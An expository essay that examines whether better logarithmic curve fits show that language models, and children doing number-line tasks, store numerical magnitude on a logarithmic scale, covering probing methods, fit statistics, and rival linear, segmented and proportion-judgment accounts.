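# What fit comparisons can and cannot reveal about magnitude encoding in language models

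## The inference from a good fit to a logarithmic code

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. The network converts a numeral such as 47 into long lists of numbers, which may hold some record of its magnitude. The magnitude is how large 47 is, as distinct from the digits 4 and 7 or the spelling "forty-seven". The form in which a system stores a magnitude is its representational format. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, argue that language models store magnitude in a compressed format close to a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Other researchers dispute this because their studies of similar models point to linear, periodic or digit-by-digit codes. Most parties to the dispute reached their conclusions by fitting rival curves to data and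 keeping the one that fitted best.

A researcher obtains one value for each numeral, fits a straight line and a logarithmic curve to the values, finds that the logarithmic curve fits better, and concludes that the system stores the logarithm of the number. Whether this conclusion follows depends on how the stored magnitude was turned into the plotted values, and on whether other curves might fit equally well. Developmental psychologists have argued over the same inference for two decades, using data on where children place numbers on a line.

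### Getting one value per numeral out of a language model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (a long number may take several), and passes them through a series of processing stages called layers. After each layer, each token has a list of activations called its hidden state. Llama-3-8B, one of the models examined in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 entries in each hidden state, so a single token gives 32 points in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers can't see a number scale in these points directly, so they first have to reduce each point to one or two values.

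One way is to train a probe, a simple model that learns to predict some property from hidden states. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method as linguists use it, where the property might be a part of speech. For magnitude, the probe is usually a linear regression. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get its prediction. Training finds the weights that minimise the squared error between the predictions and a target chosen by the researcher. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), the hidden state comes from the last token of each numeral, and the target is the base-2 logarithm of the number. The fit also includes a penalty on large weights, which helps keep a probe with thousands of weights from memorising its examples. The choice of target matters when reading these results. Although its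 title refers to the value of numbers, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) also used the base-2 logarithm as its target, for numerical stability.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no target. It finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Each numeral's value is the position of its hidden state along the leading direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, mentions that PCA was used on the hidden states of a small recurrent network in 1991. Partial least squares (PLS) is intermediate between PCA and a probe. It finds the directions along which the hidden states have the greatest covariance with a chosen target. AlQuabeh and colleagues applied both methods to the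 same models, and only the PCA projections showed systematic compression.

In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the sentence "The number is n." to the language components of several vision-language models, for every n from 1 to 100. They took the hidden state at layer 12 and found each number's position on the first principal component. They then fitted both a·log(n) + b and a·n + b to those positions and compared the scores of the two fits.

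### Scoring the curves

The score in that case was R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. To compute it, one divides the sum of the squared gaps between the data and the curve by the sum of the squared gaps between the data and their mean, then subtracts the result from 1. A curve that passes through every data point scores 1, and a flat line through the mean scores 0.

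A curve of the wrong shape can still fit with a high R². If the positions of the numbers 1 to 100 were exactly logarithmic, with no noise, a straight line fitted to them would still have an R² of about 0.80, because both the line and the logarithm rise throughout. One rising curve often accounts for most of the variation in another, so the evidence about format is in the variation that the fit leaves unexplained.

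Another weakness of R² is that adding an adjustable parameter never lowers it. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) penalizes extra parameters. For N data points and K fitted parameters, it is N·ln(SSE/N) + 2K, where SSE is the sum of squared gaps between data and curve, and a lower value is better. Small differences in fit can produce large differences in AIC. With 100 data points and equally many parameters, a curve with an R² of 0.90 has an AIC 9.5 units lower than one with an R² of 0.89, which by the usual conversion gives the worse curve less than a hundredth of the better one's support. *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, a simulation study from pharmacology, recommends AIC and related criteria over R² for choosing between nonlinear curves, and most recent work on number scales does something similar. But AIC only ranks the curves being compared, so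 one of them will come first, possibly by a wide margin, even if all of them are wrong.

### Linear, power and logarithmic codes

In a linear code, the stored quantity is proportional to n, possibly plus a constant. Equal differences between numbers are equal distances in the code, so 10 is as far from 20 as 110 is from 120. In a logarithmic code, the stored quantity is proportional to log n, and equal ratios are equal distances, so 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. A power code stores a quantity proportional to n raised to an exponent p. The code is linear when p is 1 and follows the square root of n when p is 0.5. Smaller values of p compress large numbers more strongly.

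Kopiske and Franz (2018), in *Comparing Symbolic and Nonsymbolic Number Lines*, point out that power and logarithmic codes come from different ideas about perception. Doubling a number adds a fixed amount to a logarithmic code, while it multiplies a power code by a fixed factor. As shapes on a plot, though, they belong to one family. Any n^p can be written as e raised to p·ln n, which expands into

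1 + p·ln n + (p·ln n)²/2 + …

Subtracting 1 from n^p and dividing by p gives ln n + p·(ln n)²/2 + …, and every term after the first vanishes as p approaches 0. So (n^p − 1)/p tends to ln n. For n = 100, whose natural logarithm is 4.61, the expression equals 99 at p = 1, 18 at p = 0.5, 5.85 at p = 0.1 and 4.71 at p = 0.01. The subtraction and division don't affect the shape, since a fitted curve already has a free constant and a free scale.

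The table gives the position of three numbers on a scale that runs from 1 (0%) to 1,000 (100%).

| Code | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear (p = 1) | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Power, p = 0.5 | 7% | 29% | 70% |
| Power, p = 0.1 | 26% | 59% | 87% |
| Power, p = 0.01 | 33% | 66% | 90% |
| Logarithmic | 33% | 67% | 90% |

A study that fits a power function with an exponent of 0.01 and a study that reports a logarithm have found essentially the same curve. A study that shows only that a logarithm fits better than a straight line, which has an exponent of 1, has not ruled out the milder compression produced by exponents between 0 and 1. To do that, it would also have to fit the exponent.

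### Format, noise, readout and response function

In these debates, "representation" often covers four separate things. The stored format is the average internal value for each magnitude, for instance log n. Noise is the scatter around that average across occasions. The readout converts the internal value into something observable, as when a child turns a felt size into a place on a line or a researcher projects a hidden state. The response function is the curve relating the numbers presented to the answers or measurements obtained.

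Only the response function is ever on the plot. It combines the other three, and they can offset each other. A system that stores log n and reads it out through an exponential will give perfectly linear answers; a system that stores n and reads it out through a logarithm will give logarithmic ones. (Noise means something slightly different for a language model. The network computes the same hidden state each time it receives the same text, give or take rounding, so the scatter comes from changing the words around the numeral. Cacioli placed each number in five different sentences and averaged.)

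An experiment can sometimes identify which step makes responses curve. Kopiske and Franz asked adults to place magnitudes between 1 and 200 on a bar, showing some as Arabic digits and others as clouds of dots. In a pilot with digits, a straight line explained 99% of the variance in responses. For dots, the responses curved. Because both kinds of trial used the same bar, Kopiske and Franz attribute the curvature to the step from dots to internal magnitude, not the step from internal magnitude to the bar. The shared bar was not enough to establish this, so they also checked for carry-over from one trial to the next and gave feedback. They note that the internal scale could be linear even where the response function is not.

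Noise alone can bend a response curve when the answers have a ceiling. If larger magnitudes are stored with more noise, the top of the scale cuts off more of the scatter for large numbers than for small ones, which lowers the average answer for large numbers. Cohen and Quinlan (2017), in *The log-linear response function of the bounded number-line task*, simulated respondents of this kind and found that a mixture of a line and a logarithm fitted their answers well even when the stored scale was expansive, the opposite of logarithmic. *Response to Comment on "log or linear?"* (2009), which defends a logarithmic reading of number placements by the Mundurucu of the Amazon, concedes in its abstract that the placements may not reflect the subjective scale, but objects that the linear alternative needs problematic extra assumptions.

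### Weber's law and two codes that share it

Weber's law is the best-known example of data that two formats can explain. Ernst Weber found in the nineteenth century that the smallest difference a person can detect between two stimuli grows in proportion to their size. The constant of proportion is the Weber fraction. Applied to number, the law means that 10 and 12 dots are about as hard to compare as 100 and 120, because the ratio is the same.

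Gustav Fechner took this as evidence for a logarithmic inner scale. As *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) reconstructs his reasoning, a just-detectable change in the stimulus, Δx, produces a change in sensation proportional to Δx/x, and adding up these changes from small stimuli to large ones gives a logarithm. The argument also requires the inner scale to be equally noisy everywhere, because otherwise equally detectable changes could correspond to different distances on that scale.

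Without that assumption, a linear code could also explain the fit. In a logarithmic code whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 at every magnitude, 10 and 12 are ln(1.2) = 0.182 apart, or about 1.2 standard deviations, and so are 100 and 120. A linear code with scalar variability has noise whose standard deviation grows in proportion to the magnitude n, here 0.15n. In this code, 10 and 12 are 2 apart, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.8. The pooled standard deviation is 1.66, so the two numbers are again about 1.2 standard deviations apart. For 100 and 120, the distance and the standard deviations are all ten times larger, so the ratio is the same.

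In a task that asks which of the two is larger, the logarithmic code predicts 80.5% correct answers for either pair and the linear code predicts 80.3%. This gap can't distinguish the codes, because experimenters estimate the noise level from the same data, and lowering it from 0.15n to 0.149n closes the gap. At ratios where the codes differ more, such as 2 to 1, both predict nearly perfect performance. The value 0.15 is realistic. Dehaene (2007), in *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex*, puts human adults at roughly 0.15 to 0.20 and concludes that the two models make essentially identical predictions for comparison, apart from slight asymmetries in the response curves.

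The problem extends well beyond these two codes. *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli* (Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli, 2024) expresses sensitivity as the slope of the average internal value divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Weber's law requires this quotient to fall as 1/n. A logarithmic code has slope 1/n, so it needs constant noise. A linear code has slope 1 and needs noise proportional to n. A power code has slope p·n^(p−1) and needs noise proportional to n^p, which is its own average value. For any smoothly rising code, one can calculate the noise that makes it obey the law, so discrimination data alone do not constrain the format. Zhou and colleagues add a second kind of data, people's ratings of how intense a stimulus seems, and assume that the ratings track the average internal value. This settles the format, but the result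 depends on that assumption about the readout.

Recordings from neurons seemed for a time to avoid the difficulty. Dehaene (2003), in *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law*, discusses experiments by Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller on monkeys that had learned to match sets of dots by number. Individual neurons responded most to a preferred number, and their response curves were lopsided on a linear axis but symmetrical and equally wide on a logarithmic one. Dehaene took this as support for a logarithmic code. The psychologist Randy Gallistel objected that the neurons might be receiving input from a deeper linear scale with scalar variability, which would make their curves lopsided in the same way. Dehaene replied in 2007 that one cannot keep postulating deeper levels and that the logarithmic description is the most compact. Compactness is a reasonable ground for preferring a description,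 but by relying on it Dehaene conceded that the fit had not excluded a linear scale.

### Five premises

To get from "the logarithmic curve fits best" to "the system stores magnitude logarithmically", one needs at least the following.

1. The measurement preserves the code's shape. Shifting or rescaling the stored values does no harm, but stretching one end does, and so does picking out only the parts of the system that have a certain shape. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, give a clear example from 17 language models, in which they looked for single neurons whose activity tracks number. When they ranked neurons by their linear correlation with number, every one they found rose or fell steadily, because a neuron that peaks in the middle of the range correlates badly with a straight line. When they ranked by a quadratic fit, peaked neurons turned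 up in every model, hundreds to thousands of them. The same models thus yield different-looking codes under different selection rules.

2. The candidates include the real alternatives. A candidate here has to be a format together with its noise and its readout. A linear code with constant noise is an easy opponent, since it makes 100 against 120 ten times as discriminable as 10 against 12, and beating it leaves the linear code with scalar variability untouched. The same goes for curves that nobody entered. Cacioli, who finds logarithmic spacing throughout his models, grants that any smooth compression of magnitude would have produced similar correlations, and limits his claim to the spacing.

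3. The numbers tested fall where the candidates disagree. Between 50 and 60 a logarithm is so nearly straight that a line fits it with an R² above 0.999, and AlQuabeh and colleagues suggest that narrow ranges of this sort lie behind some reports of linear codes. Telling a power code from a logarithm is harder still. Nieder and Miller's neural data covered the numbers 1 to 5, and a power function fitted them only slightly worse than a logarithm did. Arithmetic alone would lead one to expect this: over those five numbers, a logarithmic curve fitted to exact square roots scores 0.986. Dehaene's advice in 2003 was to test a wider range.

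4. The fitted variable is magnitude and not a correlate of it. The number of digits in a numeral goes up by one at 10, at 100 and at 1,000, so a system that registered only the length of numerals would produce a coarse logarithmic staircase. Frequency is a more awkward rival. Cacioli counted about six million integers in a sample of web text and found that their frequency falls off roughly as n to the power −0.77. The logarithm of such a frequency is a straight-line function of log n, which means that a system storing how common each number is, on a log scale, would pass any curve-fitting test for logarithmic magnitude.

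5. The system uses what was fitted. A probe or a projection shows that someone outside the network can recover magnitude from a hidden state, and Wu and colleagues repeat the standard warning that the network itself may never draw on it. Barez and colleagues likewise urge care about what the mere presence of information in a network licenses. This premise is necessary only for claims about processing, such as the claim that a model compares two prices by way of their logarithms. Someone who says only that the hidden states contain a direction along which numbers are logarithmically spaced can do without it, though the other four still apply.

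## The log-to-linear shift in children's number-line estimates

In the bounded number-line task, a child sees a line with a number at each end, usually 0 and 100 or 0 and 1,000, and marks where another number belongs. The child does this for about twenty numbers, each on a fresh line. The experimenter converts each mark into the number that belongs at that spot (a mark three-quarters of the way along a 0–1,000 line counts as an estimate of 750) and plots the estimates against the numbers presented. Perfect answers lie on the line y = x. Young children's answers usually rise steeply and then flatten, because the children place small numbers too far to the right and crowd large ones together near the end.

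Siegler and Opfer (2003), in *The Development of Numerical Estimation*, gave the task to second, fourth and sixth graders and to adults, using both the 0–100 and 0–1,000 lines. On the 0–1,000 line, a logarithm fitted the estimates of nearly all second graders better than a straight line did. Fourth graders split roughly in half, and the straight line fitted better for almost all sixth graders and adults. Second graders whose estimates looked logarithmic on the 0–1,000 line gave more nearly linear estimates on the 0–100 line.

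Siegler and Booth (2004) found the same change at younger ages on the 0–100 line. Kindergartners' estimates followed a logarithm, second graders' followed a straight line, and first graders were divided between the two. Not every child followed the pattern for their grade. According to figures in *Number Line Estimation Patterns and Their Relationship With Mathematical Performance* (Ruiz, Kohnen and Bull, 2023), the logarithm fitted best for over 80% of Siegler and Booth's kindergartners, but the straight line fitted best for only about 55% of their second graders.

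Siegler and Opfer proposed that a child has several representations of number at once, relies on a logarithmic one for unfamiliar ranges, and learns to use a linear one more and more widely, a change called the log-to-linear shift. They concluded that the two leading theories of the time were both wrong. Those theories held that people of all ages store number on a single scale, either logarithmic or linear with scalar variability.

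### The effect of one correction

If children improve by changing representations, the whole curve should move at once. Opfer and Siegler tested this in *Microgenetic Changes in Representations of Numerical Magnitude* (2005; journal version, *Representational change and children's numerical estimation*, 2007) with 61 second graders, chosen because a logarithm fitted their estimates on a 0–1,000 line better than a straight line did. They reasoned that a correction would help most where the two curves are furthest apart. A logarithm that passes through 1 and 1,000 has the form 144.76·ln n and is furthest from the straight line at about n = 145. It puts 150 where 725 belongs, an error of 575, compared with an error of 228 at both 5 and 725.

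Some children therefore marked 150 on the line and were then shown its correct position. Others did the same with 5 or 725, and a control group got no feedback. After one correction, a straight line fitted better than a logarithm for 85% of the 150 group, 40% of the 725 group, 33% of the 5 group, and none of the controls. Each feedback group then received six more corrections near its own number. By the end, the R² for the 150 group's median estimates had fallen from 0.95 to 0.74 for the logarithm and risen from 0.72 to 0.95 for the line. Estimates also improved far from the corrected numbers. Children who received corrections around 725 got slightly worse on those numbers and improved most between 56 and 246.

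Opfer and Siegler took this as evidence that the children had replaced a logarithmic representation with a linear one. The results are strong evidence against piecemeal repair, in which a child learns where 150 goes and adjusts the estimates for nearby numbers. They are weaker evidence about what representation the children had before. When children's estimates follow a logarithm this closely, they are most wrong where a logarithm and a line differ most. Anything that made the whole curve more accurate would therefore produce the largest improvement there, regardless of what had caused the curve.

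### The Mundurucu

American children see numbers on rulers and in elevators well before they start school. To find out how people without this exposure place numbers on a line, Dehaene, Izard and colleagues (2008), in *Log or Linear?*, tested 33 adults and children of the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with few number words and little schooling. The line on the screen had 1 dot at its left end and 10 at its right; in a separate block, the ends had 10 and 100 dots. Participants pointed to where each number belonged on the line. The numbers were presented as sets of dots, sequences of tones, or spoken words in Mundurucu or Portuguese. Participants had only two practice trials, both with the end values.

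The Mundurucu placed larger numbers further to the right, and a straight line already explained over 90% of the variance in their average placements. Dehaene and colleagues therefore fitted a linear and a logarithmic term together to test whether the logarithmic term improved the fit. It did for every kind of stimulus, though only marginally for Portuguese words. The Mundurucu treated 3 or 4 as the middle of the range from 1 to 10, close to the logarithmic midpoint of √10, or about 3.2. American adults' placements were linear for number words and for small sets of dots, which they could count, but curved for tones and for sets of 10 to 100 dots.

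Mundurucu with more schooling placed Portuguese numerals linearly, with an r² of 94.5%, but still placed Mundurucu numerals and dots logarithmically. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that the human intuition of number starts out logarithmic and that the linear number line is a cultural invention.

The curve in the averages may come from participants who used only the two ends of the line. Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann (2012), in *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group*, point out that participants tended to do this in 13 of the 35 Mundurucu runs. They then tested 14 unschooled adults of the Yupno, in Papua New Guinea, who had shown they understood the number words from 1 to 10. These adults also put the numbers only at the ends. If some people switch from the left end to the right after 2, others after 3 and a few after 6, their mean placement climbs quickly over the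 small numbers and then levels off, even though no individual's placements follow that curve. Dehaene and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation, along with parallax error and straight-line responding with different slopes for small and large numbers.

### From placements to a mental scale

All of this evidence concerns where people place numbers on a line. Inferring how they store numbers requires assuming that these placements mirror the mental scale. Slusser, Santiago and Barth (2013), in *Developmental change in numerical estimation*, say the shift hypothesis treats estimates as "direct readouts" of the representation. Kanayet and Opfer (2009), who defend the hypothesis in *Why Children's Number-line Estimates Follow Fechner's Law*, explicitly assume a one-to-one mapping between estimates and the representation.

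This assumption seemed safe for two reasons. First, people perceive the length of a line almost linearly. In the psychologist S. S. Stevens's scaling experiments, the power exponent for length was close to 1, so turning a felt magnitude into a length should add little distortion. Second, a fixed distortion in how people point would appear on every line, yet the same child's estimates follow a curve on one range and a nearly straight line on another, and the same schooled Mundurucu adults gave different curves for numerals in different languages.

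Yuan, Prather and colleagues (2019), in *Number Representations Drive Number-Line Estimates*, later added an experimental argument. They gave 90 children aged four to six a one-metre line running from 1 to 1,000. The children did poorly with numerals but well with tightly clustered dots, where the area of the cluster grew in proportion to the number of dots, so they could evidently match an extent to a position on a line. Their accuracy with numerals correlated with their counting skill and with their accuracy on scattered dots, whose overall area was not a guide to their number. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in what the children knew about numbers, but the study leaves open whether that knowledge has a logarithmic format.

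The argument from different ranges also complicates the shift hypothesis. A single logarithmic scale would bend placements on a 0–100 line too, with 10 near the middle, so the hypothesis needs a second, linear representation and a rule for choosing between the two. If either curve can appear on either range, depending on how familiar the child is with that range, few fit results could count against the hypothesis. An independent measure of familiarity would make it easier to test.

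Cantlon, Cordes and colleagues (2009) disputed the premise in a comment on the Mundurucu study. They proposed that a linear mental scale with scalar variability can produce logarithmic placements, because people place a number by how similar it seems to each end of the line. Similarity depends on how much the noisy internal values overlap, and therefore on the ratio between the numbers. On a line from 1 to 1,000, the number 150 is 150 times the left end, while the right end is less than seven times 150. So 150 seems more like 1,000 than like 1, and people place it well to the right of centre.

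Dehaene and colleagues answered in *Response to Comment on "log or linear?"* that the proposal would require people to judge fine degrees of similarity between numbers they never confuse, such as 3 and 10. People would also need separate internal measures of distance and similarity, and would have to prefer the similarity measure even when asked to put numbers at distances along a line. And the proposal doesn't explain why Mundurucu who count in Portuguese place only the Portuguese words linearly. This last objection is the hardest to meet, since a similarity judgment based on magnitude should be the same in either language. But Dehaene and colleagues explain that pattern by supposing that education adds a linear representation, which people then fail to apply to Mundurucu words, so both accounts have to add something that schooling supplies.

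Siegler and Opfer rejected the linear scale partly because scalar variability predicts that estimates will vary more for larger numbers, and children's estimates did not. Slusser and colleagues object that the marked upper end of the number line limits how much estimates can vary, so their scatter need not grow with the numbers even if the noise in the child's mind does.

### Two straight segments

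Most of these studies compared only two curves. Ebersbach, Luwel and colleagues (2008) added a third, made of two straight segments, the first steep and the second shallow. They proposed that children space numbers differently inside and outside the range they can count. A child who can count to 30 knows roughly how 10 compares with 20, but may see 60 and 80 as about the same. As Slusser and colleagues report, two segments described kindergartners and first graders better than a logarithm did, and the point where a child's two segments met correlated with how far the child could count. The link Yuan and colleagues found between counting and placement is at least as consistent with this account as with a logarithmic one.

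Moeller, Pixner and colleagues (2009) also found that two segments fit first graders' estimates on a 0–100 line well, but they put the break between one-digit and two-digit numbers, which they thought children process differently. Language models might also process numbers differently depending on how many digits they have.

A comparison without the third curve would miss such children. Suppose a child spreads the numbers 1 to 10 evenly over the left half of a 0–100 line and the numbers 11 to 100 evenly over the right half. A logarithm fitted to these hundred placements has an R² of 0.96, and a straight line has 0.90. The AIC difference of about 84 overwhelmingly favours the logarithm, although the placements follow two straight segments.

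Chesney and Matthews (2013), in *Knowledge on the line*, created this situation with undergraduates. They labelled the right end of a line .999 × 10 to the power 4.5, which is about 31,600 but which most people take for roughly 10,000. The students then placed ordinary numbers from 64 to 25,920 on the line. They spaced those below 10,000 evenly, but nearly three times as far apart as they should have been, and squeezed the rest into the remaining space. A linear fit to the placements had an R² of 0.83, a logarithmic fit 0.92 and a two-segment fit 0.99. With only eleven numbers, the difference between the linear and logarithmic fits was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 24 students and more large numbers, the linear fit had an R² of 0.75 and the logarithmic fit 0.85, a difference Chesney and Matthews call marginally significant.

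Chesney and Matthews then showed the students one slide giving the number at the midpoint of the line. Afterwards a straight line explained 99% of the variance. This resembles the sudden change that Opfer and Siegler saw after one correction, but here the students had learned what the label meant, and there is no reason to suppose that they exchanged a logarithmic representation for a linear one. Chesney and Matthews grant that children's confusion may go deeper, since adults already understand the decimal system. Their experiment shows that the curve and its abrupt straightening can arise without a logarithmic code, but not how often this happens in second graders.

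### The defence of the logarithm

The two-segment model may have an unfair advantage over the logarithmic model because it has four adjustable parameters instead of two, and a more flexible curve can fit noise in the data. Kanayet and Opfer therefore tested how well each model predicted placements on new lines. They gave second graders lines running from 0 to 100, 0 to 1,000, 900 to 1,000 and 900 to 1,900, and excluded children whose estimates were already linear on both of the first two, leaving eleven children. They compared the logarithmic model, the two-segment model, and Cantlon and colleagues' linear scale with similarity judgments.

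On the 0–1,000 line, all three accounts fit poorly, with average errors of 262, 257 and 222 that did not differ significantly. On the 900–1,000 line, the logarithmic account was off by only 8, the similarity account by 23 and the two-segment account by 75. On the 0–100 line, the two-segment account was off by 383, while a straight line, which the shift hypothesis predicts for this familiar range, was off by 5.

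The average error of 383 on a line only 100 units long arose because Kanayet and Opfer reused a curve from the 0–1,000 line. They had fitted two segments to an ideal logarithm on that line and carried the result over unchanged, reasoning that the break reflects what a child knows about numbers and should not depend on the line. But that curve reaches 645 at the number 31, far beyond the end of a 0–100 line. Ebersbach and colleagues tied the break to the child's counting range, which doesn't require the slopes to stay the same when the line changes, and the shift hypothesis had a new formula for each line. The result on the 900–1,000 line is fairer to both sides in one respect, since nobody had tested children there before, but a logarithm is almost straight over that range. When fitted directly to the children's estimates, a logarithm had an R² of 0.93 and a straight line had 0.92.

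The dispute continued in 2011, when Young and Opfer defended a single account of one-digit and multi-digit magnitudes, and Moeller and Nuerk, in *Psychophysics of Numerical Representation*, maintained that curves that look logarithmic may consist of several linear pieces. Predicting estimates on number lines with new endpoints remains a better test than comparing fits on the old lines again, provided that each account can adjust to the new endpoints by a rule fixed in advance.

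### Counting children under different sets of curves

The third curve makes the largest difference when researchers classify children individually. Ruiz and colleagues describe a study by Xu and others (2013) of six-year-olds on a 0–100 line, the same range on which over 80% of Siegler and Booth's kindergartners were classified as logarithmic. Xu's candidate models included two segments and some models of proportion judgment. A logarithm best fitted no child's estimates, while two segments best fitted about 59% of the children. The two studies tested different children, so the wider choice of curves can't be credited with the whole drop, but its size suggests that many children classified as logarithmic in the earlier studies gave estimates that were merely closer to a logarithm than to a line.

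Group curves hide differences between individual children. *Children's cognitive representation of the mathematical number line* followed 224 children from first to fifth grade. The first graders' average placements were compressed, but compression best described the placements of only 20% of the individual first graders. Even the choice of curve for a single child can be arbitrary. Ruiz and colleagues fitted five curves to each of 324 Singaporean kindergartners' estimates, and for a high percentage of the children, two or more curves had similar support.

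For most young children, the data support a weaker description than the log-to-linear shift: these children give small numbers too much space on the line and large numbers too little, and they stop doing so as they learn the range. A logarithmic representation would explain this, but so would knowing small numbers well and large ones only vaguely. Both segmented accounts still assume that a child's placement of a number reflects how large the child thinks the number is. Models of proportion judgment drop that assumption too, because on a line with two marked ends the child may be judging one number as a proportion of another.

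## Proportion judgment as another source of the same curves

A child placing 25 on a line from 0 to 100 has to judge what share of the line the number should take up. Psychologists were studying such proportion judgments, with bar graphs and mixtures of dots, well before the dispute over number lines. Their model of people's errors produces curves that can look logarithmic or linear, depending on how biased the person is and which numbers the experimenter tests.

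### From a power law to an S-shaped curve

According to Stevens's power law, the judged size of a stimulus is α·x^β, where x is its actual size, α sets the units and β describes the bias for that kind of stimulus. In 1990 the psychologist Ian Spence extended the law to proportions. He assumed that a person judging a proportion weighs the part against the remainder, and that the same power law distorts both. On a 0–100 line, the judged part is α·x^β and the judged remainder is α·(100 − x)^β. The estimate is the judged part divided by the sum of the two, times 100. Since α appears in every term it cancels, which leaves

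100·x^β / (x^β + (100 − x)^β)

with β, the bias exponent, as the only adjustable parameter.

A bias exponent of 0.5 replaces each magnitude with its square root. For the number 10, the square root of the part, 10, is 3.16 and that of the remainder, 90, is 9.49. The first is a quarter of their sum, so 10 is placed at 25. The number 50 stays at 50, because part and remainder are equal, and 90 is placed at 75. The curve rises steeply, flattens through the middle and steepens again near the right end. An exponent of 1 gives perfect answers. Above 1, as Patalano et al. (2023) note, the errors reverse and small numbers are placed too far to the left.

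The S shape depends on Spence's choice to compare the number with the remainder. A child who compared 10 with the whole 100 would place it at 100·(10/100)^0.5, or 32, and would place 90 at 95. Every estimate would be too high, and the curve would look much like a logarithm. Matthews and Chesney (2011) explain in *Straightening Up* that the remainder matters because a mark for 25 has to be 25 units from the left end and 75 from the right. People also make S-shaped errors when there are no numerals to place. In Varey et al. (1990), people judging proportions of black and white dots consistently overestimated small proportions and underestimated large ones.

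Hollands and Dyre generalised Spence's formula in 2000. Their cyclical power model applies it separately between each pair of neighbouring reference points, so a person who also uses the midpoint of the line makes the same S-shaped errors twice, once in each half. Between reference points L and U, the estimate is

L + (U − L)·(x − L)^β / ((x − L)^β + (U − x)^β).

Slusser and colleagues add a simpler "unbounded" case for young children. A child who doesn't know how large 100 is may use only the left end of the number line, and the estimates then follow Stevens's original power function. The table gives the predicted estimates for a bias exponent of 0.5, with α set to 10 in the unbounded case.

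| Number | Left end only (unbounded) | Both ends (one cycle) | Both ends and midpoint (two cycles) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 32 | 25 | 17 |
| 25 | 50 | 37 | 25 |
| 50 | 71 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 87 | 63 | 75 |
| 90 | 95 | 75 | 83 |

The bias exponent is the same in all three columns, but the estimates go from strongly curved to nearly straight. Slusser and colleagues therefore think children's estimates improve with age both because they use more reference points and because their bias exponents move towards 1. Neither change requires a child to replace a logarithmic representation with a linear one.

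### Fits to children's estimates

Barth and Paladino (2011) were the first to apply the model to children's number lines. They gave 5- and 7-year-olds a 0–100 line and compared curves by AICc, a version of AIC with an extra penalty for small samples. The two-cycle curve had the best AICc for the 7-year-olds. For children unsure of the upper number, Barth and Paladino proposed a one-cycle curve, which assumes that the child substitutes another large number for the labelled one. Matthews and Chesney report that this version fitted as well as a logarithm. Barth and Paladino also tested a model with two straight segments and found no support for it.

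Slusser and colleagues extended the work to 72 children aged 5 to 10. Each child completed one number line with a familiar range and one with a less familiar range. The table shows which curve had the lowest AICc for the group medians, and how much lower it was than the AICc of each of the two curves in the log-to-linear account.

| Ages | Line | Best curve | Lead over straight line | Lead over logarithm |
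| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–6 | 0–20 | Straight line | – | 24 |
| 5–6 | 0–100 | Unbounded power | 6 | 33 |
| 7–8 | 0–100 | Two cycles | 11 | 96 |
| 7–8 | 0–1,000 | Two cycles | 25 | 89 |
| 8–10 | 0–1,000 | Two cycles | 11 | 85 |
| 8–10 | 0–100,000 | Two cycles | 25 | 92 |

Results for individual children were more mixed. On the 0–20 line, a straight line best fitted 6 of the 20 youngest children, the unbounded power function 6, the one-cycle model 5 and the two-cycle model 3. On the 0–100 line, a logarithm best fitted 6 of the same 20. Among the 24 children aged 7 and 8, the one-cycle model best fitted 9 on the 0–100 line, the two-cycle model 8 and a straight line 7, while on the 0–1,000 line the two-cycle model best fitted 14. Models of proportion judgment best fitted 40 of the 52 children aged 7 to 10 who did the 0–1,000 line, and the bias exponents of those 40 rose with age, with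 a rank correlation of 0.65.

The older children's estimates deviated only slightly from a straight line, in an S-shaped pattern. On the 0–100 number line, the two-cycle curve had an R² of 0.990 and the straight line 0.986. The pattern appeared on all four number lines that the older groups completed, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but it would still be reasonable to call these children's estimates approximately linear.

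The evidence is weakest for the 5-year-olds, the age group for which the log-to-linear hypothesis most depends on a logarithm. On the 0–100 line, the unbounded power function fit their median estimates with an R² of 0.866, and the logarithm fit them with an R² of 0.864. The power function ranked higher mainly because it has one fewer adjustable parameter. Slusser and colleagues count it as part of the proportion account, but a child whose estimates follow it isn't judging a proportion, and its curve is close to a logarithm. At this age the two accounts differ more in how they explain the compression of the estimates than in the shape they predict.

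### The effect of the test numbers

A logarithm fitted the 7- and 8-year-olds' medians on the 0–1,000 line far worse than a straight line did, whereas *The Development of Numerical Estimation* had found the reverse for nearly all second graders, who are about the same age. Slusser and colleagues suggest that the choice of test numbers may have hidden the S shape in earlier studies. Researchers who wanted to distinguish a logarithm from a straight line drew most of their numbers from the low end, where children's overestimates are largest. Opfer and Siegler's 22 numbers included 13 below 250 and only 3 above 750, while Slusser and colleagues used 7 in each of those ranges.

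Below the midpoint, a one-cycle proportion curve with an exponent under 1 and a logarithm both climb steeply and then flatten. Above the midpoint, the logarithm keeps flattening and stays too high, while the proportion curve drops below the correct values and steepens towards the right end. Researchers can't tell the two curves apart if they test few numbers above the midpoint.

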